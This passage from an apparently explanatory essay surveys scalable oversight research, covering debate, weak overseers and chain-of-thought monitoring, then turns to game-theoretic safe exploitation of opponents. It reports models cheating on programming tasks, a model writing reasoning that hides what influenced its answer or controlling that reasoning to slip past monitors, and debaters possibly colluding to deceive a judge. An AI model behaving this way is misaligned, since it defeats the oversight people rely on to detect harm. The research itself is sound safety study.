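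Suppose a prover claims that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of the studies do. At least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be flawed to overturn the claim, so $\rho$ is 4. If a conclusion depends on all ten of its subclaims, $\rho$ is 10. When the prover can't find a stable argument for a true claim, the protocol rejects the claim, because it can't distinguish an unstable argument for a true claim from a false argument.

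The minimum reward for an honest prover is $1/\rho^{\,d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of levels of subclaims. With $\rho=4$ and five levels, that is 1/4,096. The estimator has to keep its errors smaller than this, and the bound on its computing costs grows with the square of the precision it needs, here a factor of more than 16 million. The bound also grows eightfold with each extra subclaim per level. These are upper limits and an actual estimator might need much less, but they suggest that the method suits shallow arguments with a few robust parts. (An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. The corrected version dates from July 2026.)

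### How much weaker can the judge be?

These theorems describe what the best strategies achieve, but trained models may not find those strategies. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well weaker language models oversee stronger ones in four games. They rated models on the Elo scale from chess, where a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games out of eleven. The table gives their estimates of the overseer's chance of success when the model it oversees has a general ability rating 400 points higher than its own.

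| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one player who is secretly working against the group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Prevent an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% success rate is far higher than the other games' rates but barely better than guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random succeeds half the time. The chance of success generally falls further as the gap widens. These estimates already allow for a chain of intermediate models, each overseeing a slightly stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so three steps that each work 80% of the time all succeed only 51% of the time.

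Engels and colleagues also compared how the two sides improve with general ability. Judges got better, but debaters became no more successful at persuading them. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more than overseers did, mainly because stronger models wrote working flaws more often, though they hid them no better. The estimates come from lines fitted to results from early-2025 models that were following instructions to deceive, so the pattern across the games is more informative than the exact percentages.

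Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated scientific developments that few people know about, such as mirror life. Each participant chose between two statements, read one debate and chose again. The table shows how often the judges were right before and after the debate.

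| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Individual people, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Individual people, after hearing a single AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people with weighted votes, after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The individual judges started below 50%, so they would have gained about half as much even if the debate had only made them guess at random. The people with a single adviser started slightly above 50%, so guessing at random would not have improved their accuracy. The adviser also had to defend the false statement in half of the sessions, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) warns that this can make advice look artificially bad. Even so, 57.6% is better than guessing, and combining several people's votes brought a larger improvement.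 The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance ($p=0.068$), but Carro and colleagues found no comparable gains for AI judges in most other settings either.

Earlier experiments help explain the mixed results. Debate worked best when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, because they could quote the relevant passages. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. A judge benefits much more from evidence it can check than from arguments it only partly understands.

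The form of the exchange also matters more for weak judges. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of arguing to win. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average but worsened two stronger judges' results by 3.7% and 2.8%. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used judges to train a model on mathematics. Training with a weakened judge that also saw the first debater's reply to criticism led to almost the same accuracy as training with a normal judge that saw only the claim and the criticism. Seeing the reply partly made up for the judge's weakness, but the weakened judge's verdicts remained less reliable.

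### Reading the stronger system's reasoning

A monitor can also read the reasoning that many language models write before they act. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues showed in 2025 that GPT-4o could read the reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, and detect when it was cheating on programming tasks. This worked far better than looking only at o3-mini's actions and answers.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) extended this to 13 evaluations. In each, a monitor had to predict something about a model's behaviour, such as whether it had used a hint or exploited a flaw in how its work was scored. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did much better than those that saw only actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. The exceptions included a test of whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is flattering the user,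 where monitors did very badly.

Stronger monitors made better predictions about GPT-5 Thinking, and monitors that reason did better when they spent more effort. Their predictions improved faster with effort when they could read the model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions. A more capable monitor can therefore extract more information from the same text, but only if the text contains it. OpenAI found that asking the model follow-up questions also helped, mainly because the model's reasoning about them was more informative than its answers.

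The monitor can work from an incomplete record of the reasoning. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, give the example of a model that multiplies two long numbers without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that can supply this fact can still follow the reasoning. Monitoring fails if the reasoning omits something relevant that the monitor can't supply, or includes it in a form that the monitor can't interpret. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, apply a stricter test by checking whether a person could reach the same answer from the written reasoning. A monitor that only has to determine whether a ratio exceeds 10 can often manage with less.

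OpenAI scores a monitor by essentially multiplying the share of cases it catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. This can rank monitors wrongly for a particular decision. The fourth rule in the first table scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the third only 0.6 × 0.98 = 0.59, but the third saves 399 while the fourth is worse than using no monitor. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) likewise warns that a monitor's accuracy alone doesn't show whether it will prevent harm.

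In 2025, OpenAI found no material loss of monitorability over two large training runs. On 3 September 2026, it released GPT-6 Astra and announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that this model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests that used the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. The monitor did worse on Astra than on the older model when it read only the reasoning, and generally also when it saw everything. It did better on Astra when it saw only the actions, partly because Astra's answers more often mentioned what had influenced them.

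The main cause is that Astra writes less reasoning, often omitting the evidence the monitor needs and sometimes writing nothing at all. Most of the difference disappears when Astra reasons for longer, but it remains on two of the tests. In those tests, a change to the task influenced Astra's answer, but its reasoning gave a plausible justification that didn't mention the change. A better monitor would not solve this problem, because the reasoning is consistent with both explanations.

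Astra can also control what its reasoning looks like. OpenAI asked models to follow arbitrary rules in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. When OpenAI told Astra to think about something other than the question, it described sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly. This weakens the assumption that written reasoning comes from a fixed source.

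OpenAI adds that its evidence of Astra evading monitors comes largely from tests that told it to evade them, and that in other tests Astra broke safety and security rules less often than its predecessor. OpenAI has not seen Astra hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The decline may also be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that encourages models to keep in their reasoning the distinctions that matter for their output. The method uses no feedback from a monitor, so the model doesn't learn to evade a particular one. It made behaviour easier to predict on three benchmarks.

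### What the monitor has to supply itself

A weak monitor can rely on stronger systems to find the answer, divide the argument into steps and, in a debate, look for the mistake. The monitor itself must represent what counts as harm, how bad each kind of error is and how common harm is, and it must judge single steps reliably. If its judgement is wrong in predictable ways, a debater can steer every dispute towards a question that the monitor will get wrong. Asking for more steps doesn't help, because the monitor still has to make the same kind of judgement at the end.

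A monitor can't get some information from either its own statistics or the stronger system's proofs. A strong system may be right for reasons it can't break down into steps a human could check, and then its true claims look the same as its false ones. Debate also depends on the two debaters really opposing each other. Engels and colleagues note that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge, and the judge sees only what they choose to argue about.

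A proof also covers only the claim it was made for, so an AI that can prove one output correct can't prove in the same way that it will do its next task properly. The monitor can avoid predicting this by checking every output before it takes effect. With the costs given at the start, a check that catches every harm is worth running on all outputs only if it costs less than about a tenth as much as a needless intervention.

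## How can an agent act on a compressed model without staking everything on it?

An agent that can't check its counterpart's moves before they take effect has to rely on predictions, but it can limit how much it loses if they are wrong. Suppose a player of rock, paper, scissors predicts that her opponent will play rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win scores 1 and a loss scores -1. If she is right, she averages 0.25 a round by always playing paper, but if he plays only scissors, she loses 1 a round. The equilibrium strategy, which plays each move a third of the time, averages 0 against any opponent.

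She can play paper with probability $w$ and the equilibrium strategy otherwise, which earns $0.25w$ if she is right and loses at most $w$. She can earn more for the same risk by taking the extra probability for paper from scissors alone, because scissors is her worst move against someone who favours rock.

| Her strategy (rock, paper, scissors) | Earns if the prediction is right | Loses at most |
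|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0 | 0 |
| Mixture with $w=1/3$ (2/9, 5/9, 2/9) | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| No scissors (1/3, 2/3, 0) | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Always paper (0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 1 |

The third strategy earns two thirds of the possible gain for one third of the risk, but not every game allows such a favorable tradeoff. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one of them wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Suppose this player hears that her opponent will show heads, and trusts this with weight $\lambda$. If he does show heads, she earns $\lambda$, which is $1-\lambda$ less than she could have earned. If he shows tails, she loses $\lambda$, which leaves her $1+\lambda$ below what she could have earned. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) proves that no strategy can improve on this tradeoff, so reducing the missed opportunity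 increases the risk by the same amount.

### Planning for a model that may be wrong

*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) gives a general method for finding strategies like the third one in the table. The modeller assumes its opponent follows the model with probability $p$ and is otherwise free to choose whatever strategy hurts the modeller most. The modeller's equilibrium strategy in this modified game is called a *restricted Nash response*.

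In the rock, paper, scissors example, the restricted response is the ordinary equilibrium strategy when $p$ is below 2/3, because the opponent then has enough free moves to cancel out his preference for rock. Between 2/3 and 8/9 the agent drops scissors, and above 8/9 it plays only paper.

Johanson and colleagues prove that a restricted response earns the most against the model among all strategies that are no more exploitable. Let $\sigma$ be the restricted response, $\varepsilon$ its exploitability, $v$ the value of the game, and $g(\sigma)$ what $\sigma$ earns against the model. The free part of the opponent does as much damage as possible, so $\sigma$ earns

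$$p\,g(\sigma) + (1-p)(v-\varepsilon).$$

Against the same opponent, any other strategy $\sigma'$ with an exploitability of at most $\varepsilon$ earns at least $p\,g(\sigma') + (1-p)(v-\varepsilon)$. Since $\sigma$ is a best response to that opponent, $g(\sigma)$ is at least $g(\sigma')$. By varying $p$, the modeller can trace how much the gain increases with exploitability.

Johanson and colleagues tested the method on two-player limit Texas Hold'em. They modelled seven poker programs, typically from five million hands each, and computed both a full best response and a restricted response to each model. They chose $p$ so that the restricted responses had an exploitability of about 100 thousandths of a small bet per hand. The table shows results for four of the programs in the same unit. "Worst elsewhere" is a strategy's worst result against the seven programs it was not designed to beat,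 including one that plays close to equilibrium.

| Opponent | Near-equilibrium program wins | Best response wins | Worst elsewhere | Restricted response wins | Worst elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | −231 | 85 | −23 |
| S1399 | 68 | 118 | −109 | 112 | −24 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | −557 | 293 | −29 |
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | −701 | 582 | −45 |

A60 is a very weak program, yet the best responses to the other six programs all lost to it. Against the weakest opponents, the restricted responses won much less than the best responses did, but still several times as much as the near-equilibrium program.

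The figure of 100 comes from an abstract game that merges similar hands. The real exploitability could be much higher, as it was for the competition programs that Lisý and Bowling tested.

A restricted response helps little if a player doesn't know which opponent she is facing. Averaged over all eight opponents, the seven restricted responses won between 43 and 78 per hand, and the near-equilibrium program won 56. Johanson and colleagues therefore had a learning algorithm choose among four counter-strategies during matches of 1,000 hands. Against two programs they had not modelled, the algorithm won more than the near-equilibrium program when choosing among restricted responses, but did poorly when choosing among best responses.

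Ganzfried and Sun argue that assuming the opponent might do its worst is too cautious. A modeller that is fairly confident in its model could instead allow for small errors, and they prove that a small enough error reduces winnings only slightly, even with a full best response. In practice, the error can have to be very small. S1239 and S1399 are nearly the same program, produced by running one algorithm for different lengths of time. The best response to S1239 won 106 per hand against S1239, but the best response to S1399 won only 75 against it. Restricted responses to S1239 and S1399 won 111 and 105 against S1239.

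### Opponents who feign weakness

Even with a limit on the loss per round, the total loss can grow with the number of rounds. A player who risks a third of a point per round can lose 333 points in 1,000 rounds. Her opponent can play rock until she starts to favour paper, then switch to scissors and keep winning until she notices. He need not have planned the switch. In Ganzfried and Sun's example, the cautious poker player who turns aggressive may have had a run of bad cards at first.

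Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, have a solution, although they had earlier conjectured that none existed. The modeller risks only what its opponent's mistakes have already given away. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, explain how this works. The modeller keeps a budget $k$, which starts at zero. After each round it updates the budget by

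$$k_{t+1} = k_t + u(\sigma_t, a_t) - v,$$

where $u(\sigma_t,a_t)$ is what its strategy $\sigma_t$ earns on average against the opponent's actual move $a_t$. Using the average prevents the modeller from counting its own luck as a gain. It may play any strategy whose exploitability is at most $k$, so the budget can never fall below zero, and its total expected payoff never falls below what equilibrium play guarantees.

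Suppose the opponent in rock, paper, scissors has a fourth option of making no move, which always loses. If he does this once while the agent is playing the equilibrium strategy, her budget rises to 1. She can then play paper for a whole round, and even if he answers with scissors, he only wins back what he gave away. An opponent can still feign weakness, but he must first lose at least as much as he could later gain from the deception.

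The method works only in games where an opponent can make such gifts. A strategy is a gift if it is not a best response to some equilibrium strategy of the modeller's. In poker, folding an unbeatable hand is a gift. Plain rock, paper, scissors has no gifts, because its only equilibrium strategy earns exactly 0 against every move. Even if an opponent plays rock a thousand times, a modeller playing the equilibrium strategy gains nothing from it, so her budget stays at zero and she can never begin to play paper.

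She can get around this if she is willing to risk a little of her own. Suppose she starts with a budget of 0.1 and moves probability from scissors to paper as far as it allows. If he plays rock, she earns 0.2 and her budget rises to 0.3. If he plays rock again, she earns 0.6 and the budget rises to 0.9. After one more rock she can afford to play only paper. But if he switches to scissors in the third round, she loses 0.9 and ends up just 0.1 behind. However long he pretends, he can never gain more than that 0.1 on average. (Jeary and Turrini describe an earlier method that adds a shrinking allowance every round. Its proof of safety covers only matches that go on forever.)

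Applying the method to poker is harder, because one hand reveals only a small part of the opponent's strategy. In Jeary and Turrini's version, the modeller must see the opponent's cards after the hand. The method then assumes that the opponent would have played as well as possible in every situation that didn't arise, and counts as a gift only what the opponent gave away in the observed moves.

In large games, the modeller doesn't have an exact equilibrium strategy, so Jeary and Turrini replace the value of the game with the worst-case payoff of whatever strategy the modeller has. This makes gifts more common, because any opponent who fails to find the strategy's worst weakness gives one. However, the guarantee is only as good as the starting strategy. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) also calls the traditional standard too strict, because in complex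 games even strategies that don't try to exploit anyone are exploitable.

### Checking the strategy instead of the model

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, separate the safety check from the model of the opponent. Their program begins with an equilibrium strategy and reconsiders it at set points in the match:

1. It counts how often the opponent takes each action in each kind of situation, and calculates confidence intervals that stay valid however often it looks at them.
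2. If an interval lies clearly away from the equilibrium frequency, the program assumes the smallest deviation that the interval allows. It models the rest of the opponent's play as equilibrium play.
3. It computes restricted responses to this model for several values of $p$.
4. For each candidate strategy, it calculates the most that any opponent could win against it. This figure is the strategy's *certificate*, and the program plays a candidate only if its certificate is within a chosen budget.

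Because the fourth step doesn't use the model, a wrong model can reduce the program's winnings but can't raise its exposure above the budget.

Li and Huang tested the program in Leduc Hold'em, the small game in which finer abstractions had sometimes played worse. It played 800 hands against each of 24 opponents, with a budget of 0.15 chips per hand. The table compares the program with two other methods. Gains are relative to equilibrium play, in chips per hand during the last fifth of the match.

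| Method | Average gain | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the opponent's true strategy | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Best response to the model half the time, equilibrium otherwise | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with a certificate | 0.209 | 0.15 |

The two methods that had to learn about the opponent gained about the same, but the mixture was almost 14 times as exploitable as the other. It has the same fault as the mixture in rock, paper, scissors. Against a model that is close to equilibrium, many moves are almost equally good, but a best response plays just one of them every time. A real opponent can punish this severely, and playing the best response only half the time removes only half of the exposure.

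Li and Huang also tried an opponent that feigned a weakness and then switched to the best response. The program lost 1.25 chips per hand without a budget and 0.009 with one. Their guarantee is weaker than Ganzfried and Sandholm's because it limits the expected loss per hand, not the total. A budget of 0.15 chips per hand would permit an expected loss of 120 chips over 800 hands. The exposure in these tests was lower, with no certificate above 0.069.

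The program also has to see a lot of play before it acts. Confirming that an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of 10% requires about a thousand observations of the relevant kind of situation. The program was tested against 12 opponents whose small errors were spread across the game. It exploited one of them in matches of 800 hands, five in matches of 2,400 and seven in matches of 5,000. In a larger version of Leduc, three opponents made a serious blunder in a situation that rarely came up. A player who knew about the blunder could have won at least 1.30 chips per hand, but the program didn't see the situation often enough in 800 hands and gained nothing.

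Calculating a certificate took about 3 milliseconds in Leduc, but it requires going through the entire game, which is impossible in no-limit Texas Hold'em. Lisý and Bowling could calculate only a lower bound on exploitability there, and a certificate needs an upper bound.

Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026), in *StratFormer*, adjust the deviation from equilibrium to the opponent's weakness. They trained a neural network on Leduc Hold'em to imitate a blend of the equilibrium strategy and the best response to its current opponent. If an opponent's exploitability is $e$ big blinds per hand, the weight on the equilibrium strategy is

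$$\lambda(e) = 0.35\,\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{e}{0.40}\right).$$

The network therefore trains only on the best response against any opponent with an exploitability $e$ of 0.40 or more. Caen and colleagues calculated $e$ exactly during training. In later matches the network doesn't receive $e$ and has to rely on the history of play and how often the opponent folds, calls and raises.

Against 12 new opponents, the network earned an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand more than the equilibrium strategy. Most of this came from a gain of 0.821 against one extremely aggressive opponent. The average gain against the other 11 was about 0.04. The network did worse than the equilibrium strategy against four of the six opponents that deviated least, and lost 0.171 per hand against one that called slightly too often. That opponent had an exploitability of 0.23, for which the formula gives the equilibrium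 strategy a weight of only 0.15.

Caen and colleagues measured safety by playing the network against the equilibrium strategy, where it did 0.05 worse than equilibrium play. An opponent that looked for the network's mistakes, which an equilibrium opponent doesn't do, could do more damage. An opponent's weakness indicates how much the modeller can gain by exploiting it, but not how exploitable the modeller becomes by trying. When Li and Huang compared opponents, the best response to the opponent closest to equilibrium was the most exploitable.

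### When there is no safe strategy to return to

All these methods measure risk against the payoff that an equilibrium strategy guarantees in a two-player zero-sum game. In other games, an equilibrium strategy may guarantee very little. *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) uses the example of Chicken, in which two drivers approach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends. The table lists the first driver's payoff, then the second's.

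| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **First driver goes straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

This game has an equilibrium in which only the first driver swerves and another in which only the second does. If each driver follows the equilibrium they prefer, both go straight and crash, even though each is playing an equilibrium strategy. In a third equilibrium, each driver swerves 90% of the time. A driver who plays that strategy against someone who always goes straight gets an average payoff of −1.9.

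In Chicken, the strategy with the best worst case is always to swerve, which guarantees a payoff of at least −1. But a rational opponent who expects this will go straight every time, so the cautious driver gets exactly −1. In a zero-sum game, a cautious player gives up only the chance to profit from the opponent's mistakes, whereas in Chicken caution also changes what a rational opponent will do.

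Ganzfried proposes a compromise called a *safe equilibrium*. The modeller assumes that with probability $\varepsilon$ its counterpart does whatever is worst for the modeller, and otherwise acts in its own interest. In Chicken, the 90% strategy remains suitable as long as $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.1. Above that, the first driver should always swerve, because the risk of meeting someone determined to crash outweighs the benefit of sometimes going straight. Other games can have an intermediate range of $\varepsilon$ in which the safe equilibrium strategy is neither the original equilibrium strategy nor the one with the best worst case. In an example with three targets to defend, this range is between 0.314 and 0.569.

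A safe equilibrium always exists, though finding one is at least as hard as finding an ordinary equilibrium. A modeller that has a model of its counterpart can use it in place of the worst-case part. This extends restricted Nash responses to games that are not zero-sum or have many players. But the part of the counterpart's play that the model doesn't fix pursues the counterpart's own interest and doesn't try to hurt the modeller, so the result no longer protects against a counterpart willing to harm itself.

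Damer and Gini's method, Restricted Stackelberg Response with Safety, searches for a strategy that does well if the prediction is right, accounts for a counterpart that responds in its own interest, and limits the loss in the worst case. The modeller has to specify how confident it is in the prediction and how much risk it will tolerate.

### Choosing distinctions by their worst case

A modeller can limit its risk in a similar way when it decides which distinctions to keep. Instead of the average loss used earlier, it can go by the worst-case loss, as Pynadath and Marsella suggested. If $u(x,t)$ is again the average payoff of action $x$ against type $t$, the worst-case loss from a partition $\mathcal{P}$ is

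$$W(\mathcal{P})=\max_{G\in\mathcal{P}}\;\min_x\;\max_{t\in G}\left[\max_{x'}u(x',t)-u(x,t)\right].$$

For each group, the modeller picks the action that minimises the largest loss against any member. The formula doesn't use the types' probabilities.

Suppose 95% of the client's jobs are small, and she can afford only one source of information about contractors. She could learn who is careless from references, or who is conditional from background checks. She gives small jobs to everyone she has not identified as careless, but must decide how to handle large ones. The table shows her average earnings per job if 1% of contractors are conditional, as she believes, and if the true figure is 4%. The last column shows the most she could lose on one job by treating a contractor in the wrong way for their type.

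| Source | Large jobs for contractors it does not flag | Average at 1% | Average at 4% | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| References | Hands over | 13.1 | 11.4 | 1,070 |
| References | Inspects | 12.4 | 12.4 | 30 |
| Background checks | Hands over | 12.7 | 12.7 | 30 |

If she picks the plan with the best average, she buys references and hands over the large jobs. If she first rules out any plan that could lose more than 50 in this way, then picks the best average from the rest, she buys background checks. This lowers her average by about 0.3 per job if she is right about the 1%, but she hardly has to worry about whether she is right or whether more thieves will enter the market once they learn how she chooses.

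The result still depends on which types she considers. If she adds a contractor who would burn down her house during an uninspected small job, the limit of 50 forces her to inspect every job, and her average falls to 10.15, even though such a contractor may not exist. With a worst-case rule, she doesn't have to estimate how common each type is, but she does have to decide which types to take seriously, and she has no formula for that.

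She can also use the budget method, because inspecting guarantees her 7 on a small job and 70 on a large one. Compared with inspecting, handing over a small job leaves her 3 ahead if the contractor delivers and 17 behind if he fails. Handing over a large job leaves her 1,070 behind if he steals the deposit. If she is willing to fall 17 behind in total, she can start by handing over small jobs and add 3 to her budget for each delivery. After 351 deliveries, her budget reaches 1,070 and she can hand over a large job. She could start handing over large jobs sooner by choosing at random. After 30 deliveries, her budget is 107, so she can hand over a large job with a probability of one in ten and inspect it otherwise.

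She still learns nothing from the small jobs about how he will behave on a large one, but they offset the risk of finding out. A conditional contractor would have to deliver 351 small jobs to earn one certain chance to steal, and the theft would leave her only 17 worse off than if she had inspected everything from the start. A careful contractor has to deliver just as many before she fully trusts him with a large job, and he may leave before then if another client would trust him sooner.
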